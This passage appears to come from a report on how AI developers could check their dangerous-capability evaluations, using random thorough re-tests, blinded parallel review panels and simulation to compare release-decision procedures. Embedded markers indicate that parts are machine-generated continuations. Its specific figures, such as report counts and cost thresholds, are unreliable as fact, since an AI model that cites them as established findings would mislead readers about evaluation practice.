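If a developer has only a few models a year, a 10 per cent sample might contain none of them. The developer could instead give the thorough test to half of its cleared models, chosen at random, or pool its results with those of other developers. OpenAI's planned deep dives could serve as the thorough test if low-scoring models were selected for them at random. If reviewers chose only the models that worried them, the deep dives might catch more dangerous models but would not give a reliable estimate of how many remained.

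If the thorough test misses the same models as the quiz, evaluators will still overestimate the quiz's sensitivity. The sample is most useful when the thorough test has different weaknesses from the quiz, for instance because another team runs it with different tools.

### Parallel panels and simulation

Random checks can measure how well a formula or a single test performs, but a holistic judgement also depends on who makes it. Developers could measure this dependence with a noise audit of both procedures, in which separate panels judge the same evidence. Some panels would receive all the evidence at once and reach a holistic verdict, while others would receive it in stages and follow the written rules for continuing or stopping. Developers should assign reviewers to the procedures at random, and no reviewer should know the model's name or release date.

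To see how often panels using the same procedure disagree, the developer needs at least two panels per report for each procedure. Including reports on models with known abilities would also show how often the panels are wrong. Consistency alone is not enough reason to choose a procedure, because panels using it could always agree and still clear every dangerous model.

Such a study needs more reports than any developer has published. Researchers need almost 120 reports for each procedure to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in disagreement from 34 to 18 per cent. They could write some of these reports by changing individual results in real ones, which would also show what changes affect a verdict. Reviewers may take more risks when they know no release depends on their verdict, so a developer could mix some test reports into its ordinary reviews.

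Simulation takes far fewer resources than any of these studies and can show which of them is worth running. In the two-score example, adding both scores for every model becomes better than an all-flags sequence once a miss is as bad as running about 80 second tests. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, that threshold rises to about 250. A developer that considers a miss as bad as thousands of second tests can ignore uncertainty about the correlation, but one that puts the number at 150 should measure the correlation before choosing a procedure.

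The simulation also has to include dangerous abilities that show up on only one test, because the rules rank differently for them. Developers could therefore run the comparison separately for each threat model to see whether the same procedure is best for all of them.
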